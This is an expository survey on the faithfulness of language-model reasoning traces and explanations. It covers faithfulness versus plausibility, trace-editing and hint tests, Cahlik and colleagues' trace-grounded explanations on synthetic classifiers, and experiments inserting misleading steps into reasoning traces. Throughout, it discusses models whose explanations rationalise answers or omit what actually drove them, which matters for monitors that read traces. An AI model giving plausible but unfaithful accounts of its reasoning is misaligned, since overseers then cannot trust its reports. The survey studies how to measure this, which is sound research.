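# Faithfulness of reasoning-based explanations for language models on open-domain tasks

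## What a faithful explanation is, and why open-ended tasks make it harder to test

A large language model continues a text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picking one and adding it to the text. It repeats this a few hundred times to write a chatbot's reply. Many current models first write a passage of working, in which they restate the problem, try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it. This passage is the reasoning trace, or trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. An explanation is a statement that tells a reader why the model gave its answer. The trace looks like a natural source for explanations because it comes before the answer and is part of the text the model uses to produce it, but explanations drawn from the trace are not necessarily true.

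Long traces are largely a product of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually simple version. Its model R1-Zero was rewarded for correct final answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and for putting its working between the right tags, regardless of what the working contained. During training, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with checks and changes of approach that nobody had taught, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The later model, R1, was also trained on ordinary requests whose answers no program can mark. For these, a second model scored the helpfulness of the final reply only. Other rewards did apply to the trace, for harmlessness and for keeping to one language, but none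 depended on whether the trace accurately described how the model got to its answer.

The omission can matter, at least in small models. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes training a three-billion-parameter model on 40 automatically graded tasks, then cutting its reasoning traces short at every token to see how early the final answer was already likely. On 19 of the tasks, the answer depended less on the trace after training than before. Dependence rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points, probably because the model could learn many of the other tasks without any written reasoning. It is not yet known how far these results apply to much larger models.

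### Faithful and plausible

In an invented example, a user pastes in a cover letter for a museum job, mentions that a friend finds the opening weak, and asks for advice. In its trace, the model reviews the letter, notes that the opening is generic, flags the length as a possible problem and settles on a suggestion. Its reply advises the user to cut the first paragraph and start with the exhibition they organised. When asked why, the model explains that recruiters skim and that a concrete achievement holds their attention.

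That explanation is sensible, but it may have nothing to do with why the model gave the advice. The model might have left the opening alone without the friend's remark, or it might give this advice about nearly every cover letter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction that most later work uses. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation (or a trace) reports what determined the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The museum explanation is plausible, but its faithfulness is unknown. Even if the advice is good, the explanation may be unfaithful. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, points out that an explanation can be objectively correct about the task and still misdescribe a model that reached the same conclusion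 in another way.

Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not describe how the model reached that prediction. They also reject having people rate explanations for faithfulness, because people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one, so the ratings measure plausibility instead.

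Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that any explanation simplifies, so there will always be some input on which it departs from what the model does, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can differ between models, tasks and regions of the input space. On this view, a near-perfect result on one kind of task is evidence about that kind of task, and does not establish that explanations are faithful on an open-ended task such as writing the cover letter.

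The order in which the model writes its answer and explanation also matters. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, with the answer in view, so the model can write the best defence of the answer it has already given. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik, Alves and Kordik, 2025) proposes an alternative. The model first writes a trace, then continues from it twice, once to produce the answer and once to produce a reasoning-grounded explanation. Neither continuation contains the other. In the museum case, the model would write its notes on the letter once, then turn them into advice and, separately, into reasons.

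This ties the explanation to the trace, but it doesn't guarantee that the trace determined the answer. If the friend's remark changed the advice directly, without showing up in the notes, an explanation based on the notes will leave it out too. A post-hoc explanation can also happen to be right. The labels describe how an explanation was produced, so its faithfulness still has to be tested.

### Stand-ins for a cause that nobody observes

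A direct test of faithfulness would compare a model's explanation with the real cause of its output, but nobody has that cause in a comparable form. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record every number it computes, but they cannot in general translate those numbers into the kind of reasons an explanation gives. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, concluded that the tests of the time measured self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together when someone changes the input, rather than faithfulness. A faithful model should pass these tests, but so could a model that produces its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) still describes the existing metrics as proxies, because there is no ground truth about the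 model's underlying reasoning.

So every test relies on an observable proxy that should accompany faithfulness. Most experiments on traces and explanations use one of three proxies.

One test is to edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this on eight multiple-choice tasks, with traces that averaged four sentences. They cut the trace off after each sentence, or replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. If the answer stays the same however the trace is edited, the model probably didn't rely on the trace. But Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the test assumes the model needs the trace. A model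 that can answer an easy question unaided will ignore a damaged trace even if the original described its reasoning well. A changed answer doesn't prove the trace is faithful either, because an answer can depend heavily on a trace that leaves out the friend's remark.

Another stand-in is to change the input and check what the model mentions. An input changed to see whether the output also changes is called a counterfactual. The template for this kind of test is a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which Parcalabescu and Frank describe. The experimenters planted a cue in multiple-choice prompts, such as a remark that the suggested answer was A, or a series of worked examples whose answers were all A. If the cue changed the model's answer and the trace did not give the cue as a reason, the trace counted as unfaithful. Later papers call such a cue a hint and use "verbalisation" to mean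 mentioning a factor as a reason.

In a hint test, the experimenter plants the cause and so knows one thing that moved the answer, but the test covers only that one thing. Someone also has to judge whether the explanation's wording counts as mentioning the hint, which is harder than it sounds. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, left hint tests out of their comparison of metrics because the scores are sensitive to how that judgment is made.

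The remaining stand-in is prediction. If an explanation reports what drives a model, a reader who has seen it should be able to predict the model's output on related inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked whether dolphins swim, answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's output on counterfactuals like the starfish question. The observer, here called the predictor, may be a person or another model.

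Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to measure this for free-form explanations. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models of that time, they found no correlation between how accurately people could predict the model's behavior from an explanation and how plausible people found it, which gives some empirical support to the distinction between convincing and informative explanations.

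A faithful explanation is still not always simulatable. A printout of the model's weights, as Chen and colleagues note, is perfectly faithful, but no human could predict anything from it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, though the highlights don't show how it works. A predictor may also do well by knowing how such models tend to answer, so a prediction score means little without a comparison to predictors who never saw the explanation.

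Proxy tests for faithfulness often disagree with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and got different results from different tests. Sun and colleagues trained models to score better on one trace-editing metric and checked whether their scores on other metrics improved too. Scores on another metric of the same family improved in 45 of 72 configurations on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, which suggests some overlap but far from a single underlying quantity. They also tested a metric that removes the knowledge behind a step of the trace from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Training on that metric improved scores on the others more consistently. But both datasets were multiple-choice, and the weight-based method, like the others, needs an answer whose change is easy to detect.

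### What a synthetic task supplies

The synthetic tasks of Cahlik and colleagues avoid many of these problems by design. The model learns to imitate a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, which sorts an input through a series of yes/no comparisons. The experimenters know the classifier's rule because they wrote it. There are two possible answers, and the reasoning has one step per comparison, so a program can count and check the steps. The experimenters still don't know how the network reproduces the rule internally, but they can tell when a step in an explanation is wrong.

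In the cover letter example, no rule defines good advice, so there is no list of correct reasons to check an explanation against.

Open-ended tasks also lack a small set of possible answers. The wording differs each time the model runs on the same request, so checking whether the answer changed is useless. The experimenter has to pick a feature of the reply, such as the advice to cut the opening, and estimate how often it occurs by resampling (running the model many times from the same point). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this for real user prompts, with 30 responses to each, and measures how the rate of a behaviour changes when the prompt changes. The range of possible replies also makes prediction harder. Limpijankit and colleagues observe that a reader told "the summary should include the key event" can predict what a news summary will mention, but never its exact words.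 A test has to give the explanation credit for narrowing the range of possible outputs.

Open-ended tasks also make the individual steps of a reasoning trace harder to test. An experimenter can plant a mistake only in a statement that can be wrong. When one of Lanham and colleagues' algebra traces works out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, it is easy to see what a wrong version would be, but a note that a letter's tone could be warmer has no wrong version. A trace about a letter may also drop an idea and return to it later, which makes it hard to tell where one step ends or which mention of the idea mattered.

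Somebody therefore has to read all this text and decide whether the reply contains the feature and whether the explanation mentions the cause. At the scale these experiments need, this is usually done by an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores other models' text. The same problem arises in training, where *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, finds that rewards based on checkable answers fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. In a test of faithfulness, the judge's errors directly affect the result.

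*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes measures meant to work on any task, but validates them on multiple-choice science questions with planted hints, using only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Those cases provide an outside criterion for checking the measures.

A task can differ from the synthetic case in two ways, separately or together. The trace can become longer and looser while the task stays closed, with a single right answer or a small fixed set of possible answers. A competition problem, for example, may take thousands of tokens of reasoning and end in one number. The question and the answer can also become freer while the trace stays short. A hiring decision about a realistic application is only partly open, since the question is messy but the answer is still yes or no. A news summary is open-ended, because the answer is free text and many different versions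 would do. A reasoning model's advice on a cover letter differs from the synthetic case in both ways, so if its explanation is unfaithful, that result alone cannot show whether the long trace or the open question was the cause.

We can order the experiments by these departures. The first use synthetic classifiers, and the next have longer traces but still have checkable answers. After that, the questions and answers become more open-ended, starting with multiple-choice questions with hints, then decisions on hiring, loans and admissions and predictions of yes/no answers, and finally news summaries, medical advice and real users' requests.

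## Explanations generated from a reasoning trace on synthetic classification tasks

Cahlik and colleagues built their experiment around a simple way of ordering the text a model writes. Let H stand for the conversation up to the user's latest question, including the model's earlier answers. The model continues H with a trace, R. The chat software then adds a one-word command, ANSWER or EXPLAIN, and the model continues from there:

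- R = LLM(H)
- A = LLM(H · R · ANSWER)
- E = LLM(H · R · EXPLAIN)

The dots join pieces of text end to end, and A is the answer and E the explanation. To get both, a user runs the model twice, starting each run at the end of R. The paper calls this a joint predict-explain approach.

Separating the explanation from the answer is meant to stop the model from inventing reasons, which is the weakness of post-hoc explanations. A model that has just written "the mortgage is refused" can find something in almost any application to justify the refusal. If the model can't see the answer, it has no conclusion to justify, and the trace is the obvious source for its explanation. The separation also keeps the explanation from influencing the answer, which it could do if it were written first.

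The separation is less complete in practice than in the formulas because the traces in this experiment end with the decision. When the model writes the explanation, it cannot see the sentence "the mortgage is refused", but it can see the digit that means the same thing. It still has little room to rationalise, because the trace also lists every intermediate decision and the model was trained to put those into words. A loose trace that ended "so I'll tell them to cut the opening" would also reveal the answer, but it would not limit rationalisation in the same way.

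### Three classifiers and their compressed traces

In all three tasks, the model has to imitate a small classifier whose rule the experimenters wrote. In the logistic regression task, it has to multiply each of eight input numbers by its own random weight, add up the products and output 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The decision tree task takes two numbers through seven comparisons with random thresholds. Each result determines the next comparison, and the last one leads to a class of 0 or 1. The mortgage task also uses a tree, but the experimenters designed it by hand and put it into words. Its inputs come from real US mortgage applications filed in 2022, but its review process is fictional.

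A program generated the reference trace, answer and explanation for every input. The explanations spell out each step, while the traces hold only what the model needs to reconstruct those steps, ordered so that it can work out each item from the earlier ones. Traces for logistic regression list every product and running total, and those for decision trees give one binary digit per comparison. Cahlik and colleagues call this compressed chain-of-thought reasoning, and chose it because they considered ordinary written-out reasoning too expensive for general use.

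One applicant in the mortgage data requests $115,000. The applicant is between 25 and 34, earns $83,000 and has a debt-to-income ratio under 20%, and the loan-to-value ratio is 92.266. The reference trace is "1,0,0,0,1", and the answer is that the mortgage is issued. Each of the first four digits is 1 if a value is above its threshold and 0 if it isn't, and the last digit is the decision. The explanation has one sentence for each digit: the loan-to-value ratio is above 79%, the income is below $110,000, the applicant is no older than 34, the debt-to-income ratio is no higher than 40%, and therefore the mortgage is issued.

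Even here, the explanation is only partly a copy of the trace, because the digits don't include the thresholds or the names of the quantities. To turn the first 1 into a sentence about loan-to-value ratios and 79%, the model has to use what it learned about the tree during training.

Cahlik and colleagues fine-tuned five open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo, Mistral 7B, Zephyr SFT and Phi-4) on data from 2,000 inputs per task and tested them on 200, so a score difference of 0.005 is a single input. They compared three training setups: separate models for answers and explanations, one model for both without a reasoning trace, and one model for both with a trace. Every explanation ends by stating a class, so a program can extract the class from both the answer and the explanation. The alignment rate measures how often the two classes match.

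### Better agreement, worse explanations

The table gives the range across the five models when one model learned both answers and explanations.

| Task | Trace | Answer accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Alignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no | 0.470–0.640 | 0.990–1.000 | 0.470–0.630 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.890–1.000 | 0.875–1.000 | 0.965–1.000 |
| Decision tree | no | 0.450–0.520 | 0.975–0.995 | 0.435–0.505 |
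| Decision tree | yes | 0.715–0.875 | 0.715–0.875 | 0.995–1.000 |
| Mortgage tree | no | 0.810–0.865 | 0.935–0.990 | 0.820–0.875 |
| Mortgage tree | yes | 0.970–1.000 | 0.970–1.000 | 1.000 |

With a reasoning trace, the few alignment rates below 1.000 come entirely from outputs that the scoring program couldn't parse. For every model on every task, the answer and the explanation matched whenever the program could read a class from both. For Mistral 7B, near-perfect agreement also held on trees of other depths, although accuracy tended to fall as the trees got deeper.

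On the decision tree, the alignment rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.480 without a trace to 1.000 with one. The low rate seems to reflect mostly the model's inability to do the task in one step, rather than a tendency to misreport itself. Without a trace, its answers were right on 47.5% of inputs, about chance, while its explanations reached the right class on 98.5%. If the errors in the two outputs were unrelated, the answers and explanations would agree on 0.985 × 0.475 + 0.015 × 0.525, or about 47.6% of inputs, close to the measured 48.0%.

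With a reasoning trace, answers and explanations were each right on 74.5% of inputs. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on about 62% of inputs (0.745² + 0.255²). Accuracy alone therefore accounts for a rise in agreement from 0.48 to about 0.62. The rest of the rise, to 1.000, comes from the answer and the explanation being wrong on the same inputs, as one would expect of two outputs with a common source.

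Explanation accuracy fell from 0.985 to 0.745. When the model writes an explanation without a trace, it works through the full solution, writing each number next to its threshold and then the result. With a compressed trace, it has to make the same comparisons without writing them out, recording only a digit. It makes more mistakes this way, and the explanation then repeats them. Cahlik and colleagues suggest the same cause, that the explanations are more thorough than the traces.

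The explanations generated without a trace were 98.5% accurate about the tree, but they were useless as descriptions of the model, whose answers were close to random. The explanations generated from a trace are only 74.5% accurate about the tree, but they seem to describe the model much better. That makes them better for someone auditing the model. The benefit is less clear for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a decision, because on a quarter of inputs the model now gives a wrong answer with a matching wrong explanation. Without a trace, a mismatch between the answer and the explanation gave a warning, though a very noisy one.

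Explanations can probably be grounded in a trace without this trade-off. On logistic regression, where the trace includes the running totals, three of the five models scored at least 0.995 on both answers and explanations. On the mortgage tree, which has shorter paths, no model scored below 0.970. A fuller trace for the depth-7 tree might well have kept the explanations accurate, but it would have used more tokens.

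For Llama 3 8B on the decision tree, the paper also breaks down the errors by step. The trace and the explanation agreed on every comparison and on the final class, so one row of figures describes both:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Final class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.5% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 89.5% | 83% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

The model almost never makes a mistake in the first three comparisons, but its accuracy then falls steadily, as expected in a tree, where one wrong turn puts every later comparison on the wrong branch. The explanation reproduces each of these mistakes. This is stronger evidence than the alignment rate, which covers only the final class, and it makes it unlikely that the model solved the problem again when it wrote the explanation.

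Training one model to both answer and explain did not by itself produce the agreement. Without a trace, Llama 3 8B's alignment on the tree was 0.480 with either joint or separate training, and on logistic regression joint training cut Mistral NeMo's alignment from 0.880 to 0.530. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues, 2024) had suggested that a single model might help. It compared one model trained to generate both explanation and answer with a pair in which a frozen model explained and a trained one answered. The single model scored higher on two commonsense question sets, both on how much its accuracy dropped when the researchers swapped in another question's explanation and on how useful its explanations were to a smaller model learning the task. But in that setup the explanation is part of the text that leads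 to the answer, so it serves as a trace. The two results are consistent if agreement depends on shared text rather than shared weights.

None of the training conditions has the model answer first and then explain with the answer in view, although the scheme is supposed to improve on that arrangement. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes such a condition, in which a model receives a question and a predicted answer and is prompted to explain why the answer is correct. On the synthetic tasks, a model explaining post hoc could score a perfect alignment rate by repeating the class it had just been given. The alignment rate can therefore show that sharing a trace works better than sharing no text, but it can't show that a grounded explanation is more faithful than a post-hoc one. A later experiment on free-text answers makes that comparison.

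### From agreement to faithfulness

Cahlik and colleagues present their explanations as faithful because the explanations agree with the answers. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to earlier tests also applies here. Agreement between outputs shows self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They point out that the parts of the network that produce answers and explanations may not even share parameters.

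They add that passing such a test on a single example is only provisional, because the next edit might expose an inconsistency. Their example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models did well on it, but biases in the dataset often let a trained model give the right verdict from the second sentence alone. Researchers took some time to notice this, since nothing in the models' ordinary behaviour had shown it.

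The alignment rate is especially poor at showing whether the answer depends only on the trace. The answer and explanation will match if the model copies a class from the trace into both. They will also match if the prompt influences the answer directly, as long as that influence favors the same class as the trace or is too weak to change the answer. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies a similar trace-first design to mobile network management, splits the joint probability of a trace t and a label y, given an input x, into p(t | x) · p(y | x, t). In the second factor, the label depends on the input as well as the trace, so some of what determines the label may bypass the trace.

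Cahlik and colleagues went beyond agreement in one test. They took traces from the trained Llama 3 8B, flipped comparison digits and final classes at random, and had the model write answers and explanations from the altered traces. Almost all the changes carried over into both the answers and the explanations.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) explains that different causal structures can produce identical observations but respond differently to interventions. For example, a model might work out the answer from the prompt and ignore its trace, while its explanation copies the trace. If the model applied the same imperfect version of the rule in both the trace and the answer, the answer and explanation would agree on every input, but flipping a digit in the trace would change only the explanation. The answers changed too, which rules out this structure, at least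 for this model.

Parcalabescu and Frank would still classify the flipping test as a test of self-consistency, as they do with Lanham and colleagues' planted mistakes, because it too uses only outputs. That seems right as a description of the test, but it understates the evidence. The flips show that the trace affects the answer, which agreement alone could not show.

How much the flips show depends on which digits were responsible, and Cahlik and colleagues don't report flips of comparisons separately from flips of the final class. An answer on the tree task is just a class, so the model can produce it by copying the last digit of the trace without using the seven before it. The explanation would then list comparisons that had no influence when the model wrote the answer, though they could still have determined the last digit while the model was writing the trace. One could test this by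 flipping a comparison, deleting everything after it and letting the model finish the trace. In the step-by-step table, the final class is right exactly as often as the seventh comparison, which is encouraging but again shows only agreement. *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?* handles a related problem by removing explicit statements of the answer from a trace before passing it to a second model, so that the second model has to use the reasoning to reach the same conclusion. The equivalent here would be to drop the last digit.

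The reverse intervention, changing the prompt and keeping the trace, would measure the bypass directly. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) borrows its terms from causal mediation analysis. The direct effect is how much a new question changes the answer without going through the reasoning, and the indirect effect is how much it changes the answer through the reasoning. On the mortgage task, one could pair one applicant's details with another applicant's trace and see which the answer matches.

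The flips are some evidence on this, because an altered trace contradicts the prompt and the answer mostly followed the trace. But they probably come from an easy case. The paper doesn't name the task, but the surrounding analysis concerns the depth-7 tree, where no model did much better than chance without a trace. A model with no other way to reach the answer has to rely on its trace. The mortgage task would be a harder test, because the models got 81% to 87% of answers right there without any trace, so they had another way to reach the answer, even if it was only a guess based on one or two features. On logistic regression, too, Mistral NeMo reached 89% after training on answers alone.

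*Faithfulness as Information Flow* says a faithful trace needs three properties, none of which implies the others. A trace is sufficient if knowing it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if, given the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. It is necessary if changing it changes the answer. A compressed trace is sufficient almost by design, because it ends with the class, and the flipping test is evidence that it is necessary. Llama 3 8B's answers on the tree always matched the class in the trace, so the traces were also complete on those inputs.

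But those prompts hardly tested completeness, because they contained only two numbers and the rule used both. Suppose a mortgage application also included a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the note changed the answer but not the trace, the answer and explanation would disagree and the alignment rate would drop, as it should. If it changed a digit in the trace, the answer and explanation would both follow that digit. The alignment rate would stay at 1.000, and the explanation would cite income and loan-to-value ratios without mentioning the manager. The scheme ties both outputs to the trace but does not establish what influenced the trace, and much of the trouble on real requests could arise there.

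The reference explanations describe the experimenters' tree, and training rewarded the models for reproducing them, so a correct description of the tree may reflect little more than that training. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) avoids this problem in another synthetic test by comparing a model's reports with its own behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using particular weights for the attributes of each option. They then estimated the weights each model used from its decisions and asked the model to report them. The reports correlated with the estimated weights, and training on accurate reports improved them further. Reports from the original models, which had never learned these preferences, hardly correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge of what people tend to value can't explain the result. The researchers remain agnostic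 about whether the models introspect.

### What assistant data would have to supply

Cahlik and colleagues describe it as straightforward to extend the scheme to wider domains, and even to general-purpose assistant data, by replacing the compressed traces with ordinary chain-of-thought or DeepSeek-R1-style reasoning. Generating the traces is easy because many models now write them by default, but the rest of the design is harder to transfer.

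Training requires a reference trace, answer and explanation for every input. For the trees, a program writes all three from the same rule, so they are consistent by construction. For a request to improve a cover letter, an existing model can provide a trace and a reply, but there is no reference explanation because nobody knows why the model gave that advice. A person could write a sensible explanation, but training on it would teach the model to give explanations that sound sensible, whether or not they are faithful.

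Truly faithful explanations are unavailable as training targets, so *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs substitutes that are expected to be more faithful than the model's unprompted explanations, but not necessarily fully faithful. Each substitute is a word in the input that influences the model's prediction. For a text the model labels as hateful, for example, the explanation might be the single word "hate". This works because the task has labels and the explanation is one word long. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for an open-ended response, such as three paragraphs of career advice.

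A model can generate explanations without reference examples by summarising a reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* does this with a prompt for the key events and outcomes in under 250 words. The summary is reasoning-grounded in the sense that it comes from the trace, but the model has not been trained to carry over each step, and it has to leave out most of the steps when the trace is several thousand words long. An accurate summary can therefore still omit the one consideration that mattered.

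The alignment rate would not work on open-domain tasks either, because it requires both the answer and the explanation to name a class. For example, the advice "cut the first paragraph" and the explanation "recruiters skim" name no classes that a program could compare. Someone would have to judge whether the reason fits the advice, but a good rationalisation would also fit, so this judgement would not show that the explanation is faithful.

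The same problem affects another of the paper's suggestions, a training loss that penalises mismatches between trace, answer and explanation. On the synthetic tasks there was hardly any mismatch to penalise. On open-ended ones, a model could lower the penalty by writing explanations that suit its answers better, which is the behaviour the loss was meant to prevent. More recent proposals use targets that are harder to satisfy this way. *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava) uses reinforcement learning to train an explanation model whose explanations should reflect and predict another model's observable behaviour. *Position* (2026) accepts that many tests of traces measure self-consistency but still argues for training on it. In one of its examples, researchers change the factors in a prompt that the trace identified as decisive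 and check whether the model then behaves as the trace implied. For the mortgage application, that would mean lowering the loan-to-value ratio below 79% and checking whether the model takes the other branch. An explanation written only to fit the original answer would often fail this test, because the test checks what it implies about a case the model hasn't answered yet.

No published follow-up appears to have trained the full scheme on general assistant data. The closest later design, *CRAFT*, still uses structured inputs and a fixed set of labels. It keeps a trace only if the label can be recovered from the trace and the input together, so the check requires a correct label. The check is also fairly weak when the label can be recovered from the input alone, because an empty trace could then pass.

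## Whether the final answer depends on a long reasoning trace

An explanation drawn from a reasoning trace explains the answer only to the extent that the answer depends on the trace. On the synthetic trees, the answers seemed to depend on the traces, because flipping digits in a trace changed most of them. A reasoning model's trace on a hard science question is much longer and less structured, and the model often writes a further explanation before it states its answer. There are therefore more points at which the answer can diverge from the trace, and the same test can't be used because the trace has no row of digits to flip.

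Researchers have tested whether the final answer depends on the reasoning trace by editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. They have also tried to estimate how much of the information that determines the answer passes through the trace.

### Inserting misleading steps

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited reasoning traces for six open models. Four of them (R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B, named for their billions of parameters) learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1 were themselves trained with reinforcement learning, and Skywork-OR1 started from R1-32B. The multiple-choice questions included 198 graduate-level science problems from GPQA and 88 factual recall questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Most of the reported figures use traces written by two other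 models, so that all six models received the same text.

GPT-4o-mini first split each trace into steps and labelled each step. A continuing step carries on from the one before. A backtracking step checks or revises earlier work or tries another approach, usually after a word like "wait" or "alternatively".

It is hard to choose which error to insert, because a mistake in one line of algebra may belong to an approach that the model later abandons. An unchanged answer is then little evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the trace. Xiong and colleagues therefore inserted false restatements of the answer options, which ought to matter whichever approach the model ends up using. They either moved every option up a letter, so that the text under B was now under A, or made a small change to the option that the trace had favoured so that it became wrong. They inserted each false list as a continuing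 step ("Let me check the options again") and as a backtracking step ("Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in"), near the start, middle and end of the trace, which gave twelve edits per trace.

The model then wrote the rest of the trace, and an LLM judge classified the result. If the model identified the list as false and rejected it, it scored 1 for keeping its original conclusion. If it adopted the list or showed no sign of detecting the error, it scored 1 for changing its conclusion to the one the list implied (from B to A in the shifted version). Anything else scored 0.

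On average, the six models scored between 46% and 58% on GPQA and between 49% and 68% on MMLU, with the 7B and 8B models lowest on both. However, a score of 0 doesn't always mean that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. In one trace, QwQ was reasoning toward "B) 19%" when the inserted list put 19% under C. It didn't mention the list and concluded "B) 19%". The judge counted this as following the false step, so the unchanged B scored 0, but the model may have relied on the question, which was still in its context with the options in the right order.

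In another case, QwQ explicitly rejected the false list but still switched from C to B. The switch looks inconsistent, but any inserted text can tip a close decision, and the experiment has no harmless insertion for comparison. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) included one in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, which tested ten models that take both images and text. They opened each trace with a sentence that promised to examine the image carefully but made no claim about it. On questions about everyday scenes that the models could otherwise answer, 94% of the answers stayed correct, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of a false sentence.

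The comparison between kinds of step has a similar weakness. With the shifted list, QwQ's score on GPQA was 40% for continuing steps and 69% for backtracking steps. Xiong and colleagues suggest that backtracking prompts a model to re-evaluate. However, only the backtracking version appeals to a reliable outside source, which could explain the difference just as well.

### Changing the conclusion from B to C

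A grounded explanation starts at the end of the reasoning trace, so it depends most on the step from there to the final answer. Xiong and colleagues tested that step by changing only the trace's conclusion.

Suppose a trace has argued its way to B. In the direct version of the edit, the researchers append a remark that, after all this, the final answer should be C. In the plausible version, GPT-4o-mini writes a short argument that leads to C. The model then answers from the edited trace in two ways, once immediately and once after writing whatever explanation it likes. Draft reliance ("draft" is the paper's word for the trace) is 1 if the two answers match. Draft-answer consistency is 1 if an answer matches the conclusion now in the trace, which is C. The possible outcomes, leaving aside A and D, are these:

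| Immediate answer | Answer after explaining | Draft reliance | Consistency, immediate | Consistency, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that answers B both times gets the maximum score for reliance, even though it did not use the new conclusion. The score shows only that the text after the trace did not affect the answer, so a model that never used the trace could score 100%.

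The next table gives the averages in percent, with the within-trace scores from the earlier test alongside.

| Model | Within trace, GPQA | Within trace, MMLU | Reliance, GPQA | Reliance, MMLU | Consistency, GPQA | Consistency, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 45.5 | 57.2 | 48.7 | 80.3 | 39.7 | 78.3 |
| R1-8B | 46.1 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 78.4 | 43.5 | 57.3 |
| R1-14B | 55.0 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 93.1 | 46.4 | 64.6 |
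| R1-32B | 57.8 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 94.5 | 40.8 | 81.8 |
| QwQ | 58.1 | 65.6 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 19.5 | 13.4 |
| OR1 | 55.9 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 78.1 | 29.9 | 49.6 |

On GPQA, QwQ has the highest reliance and the lowest consistency, so it must often have given the same answer both times and ignored the new conclusion. It is debatable whether this is unfaithful. If a trace contains a thousand words of reasoning for B but its last sentence states C, a model that answers B has arguably followed the trace better than one that answers C. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from the stated conclusion can improve accuracy, but they want monitors to be able to rely on it.

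On GPQA, the drop in reliance on the trace is more worrying for grounded explanations. For most of the models, writing an explanation before answering changed the answer about 30% of the time. R1-7B gave the swapped answer on 77% of directly edited GPQA traces when it had to answer at once, but on only 23% when it could explain first. In one QwQ example, about what share of Tunisians fit some description, the trace ends with B. The model answers B if it must answer immediately, but when it can explain first, it cites a survey, rules out "39% or higher" and answers A. Cahlik and colleagues' scheme would take the explanation from the end of the trace, before the model switched to A, so the result would be an explanation for B. Their models answered in a few words, so the problem didn't arise. QwQ wrote about 1,100 tokens after the trace, enough for a second round of reasoning.

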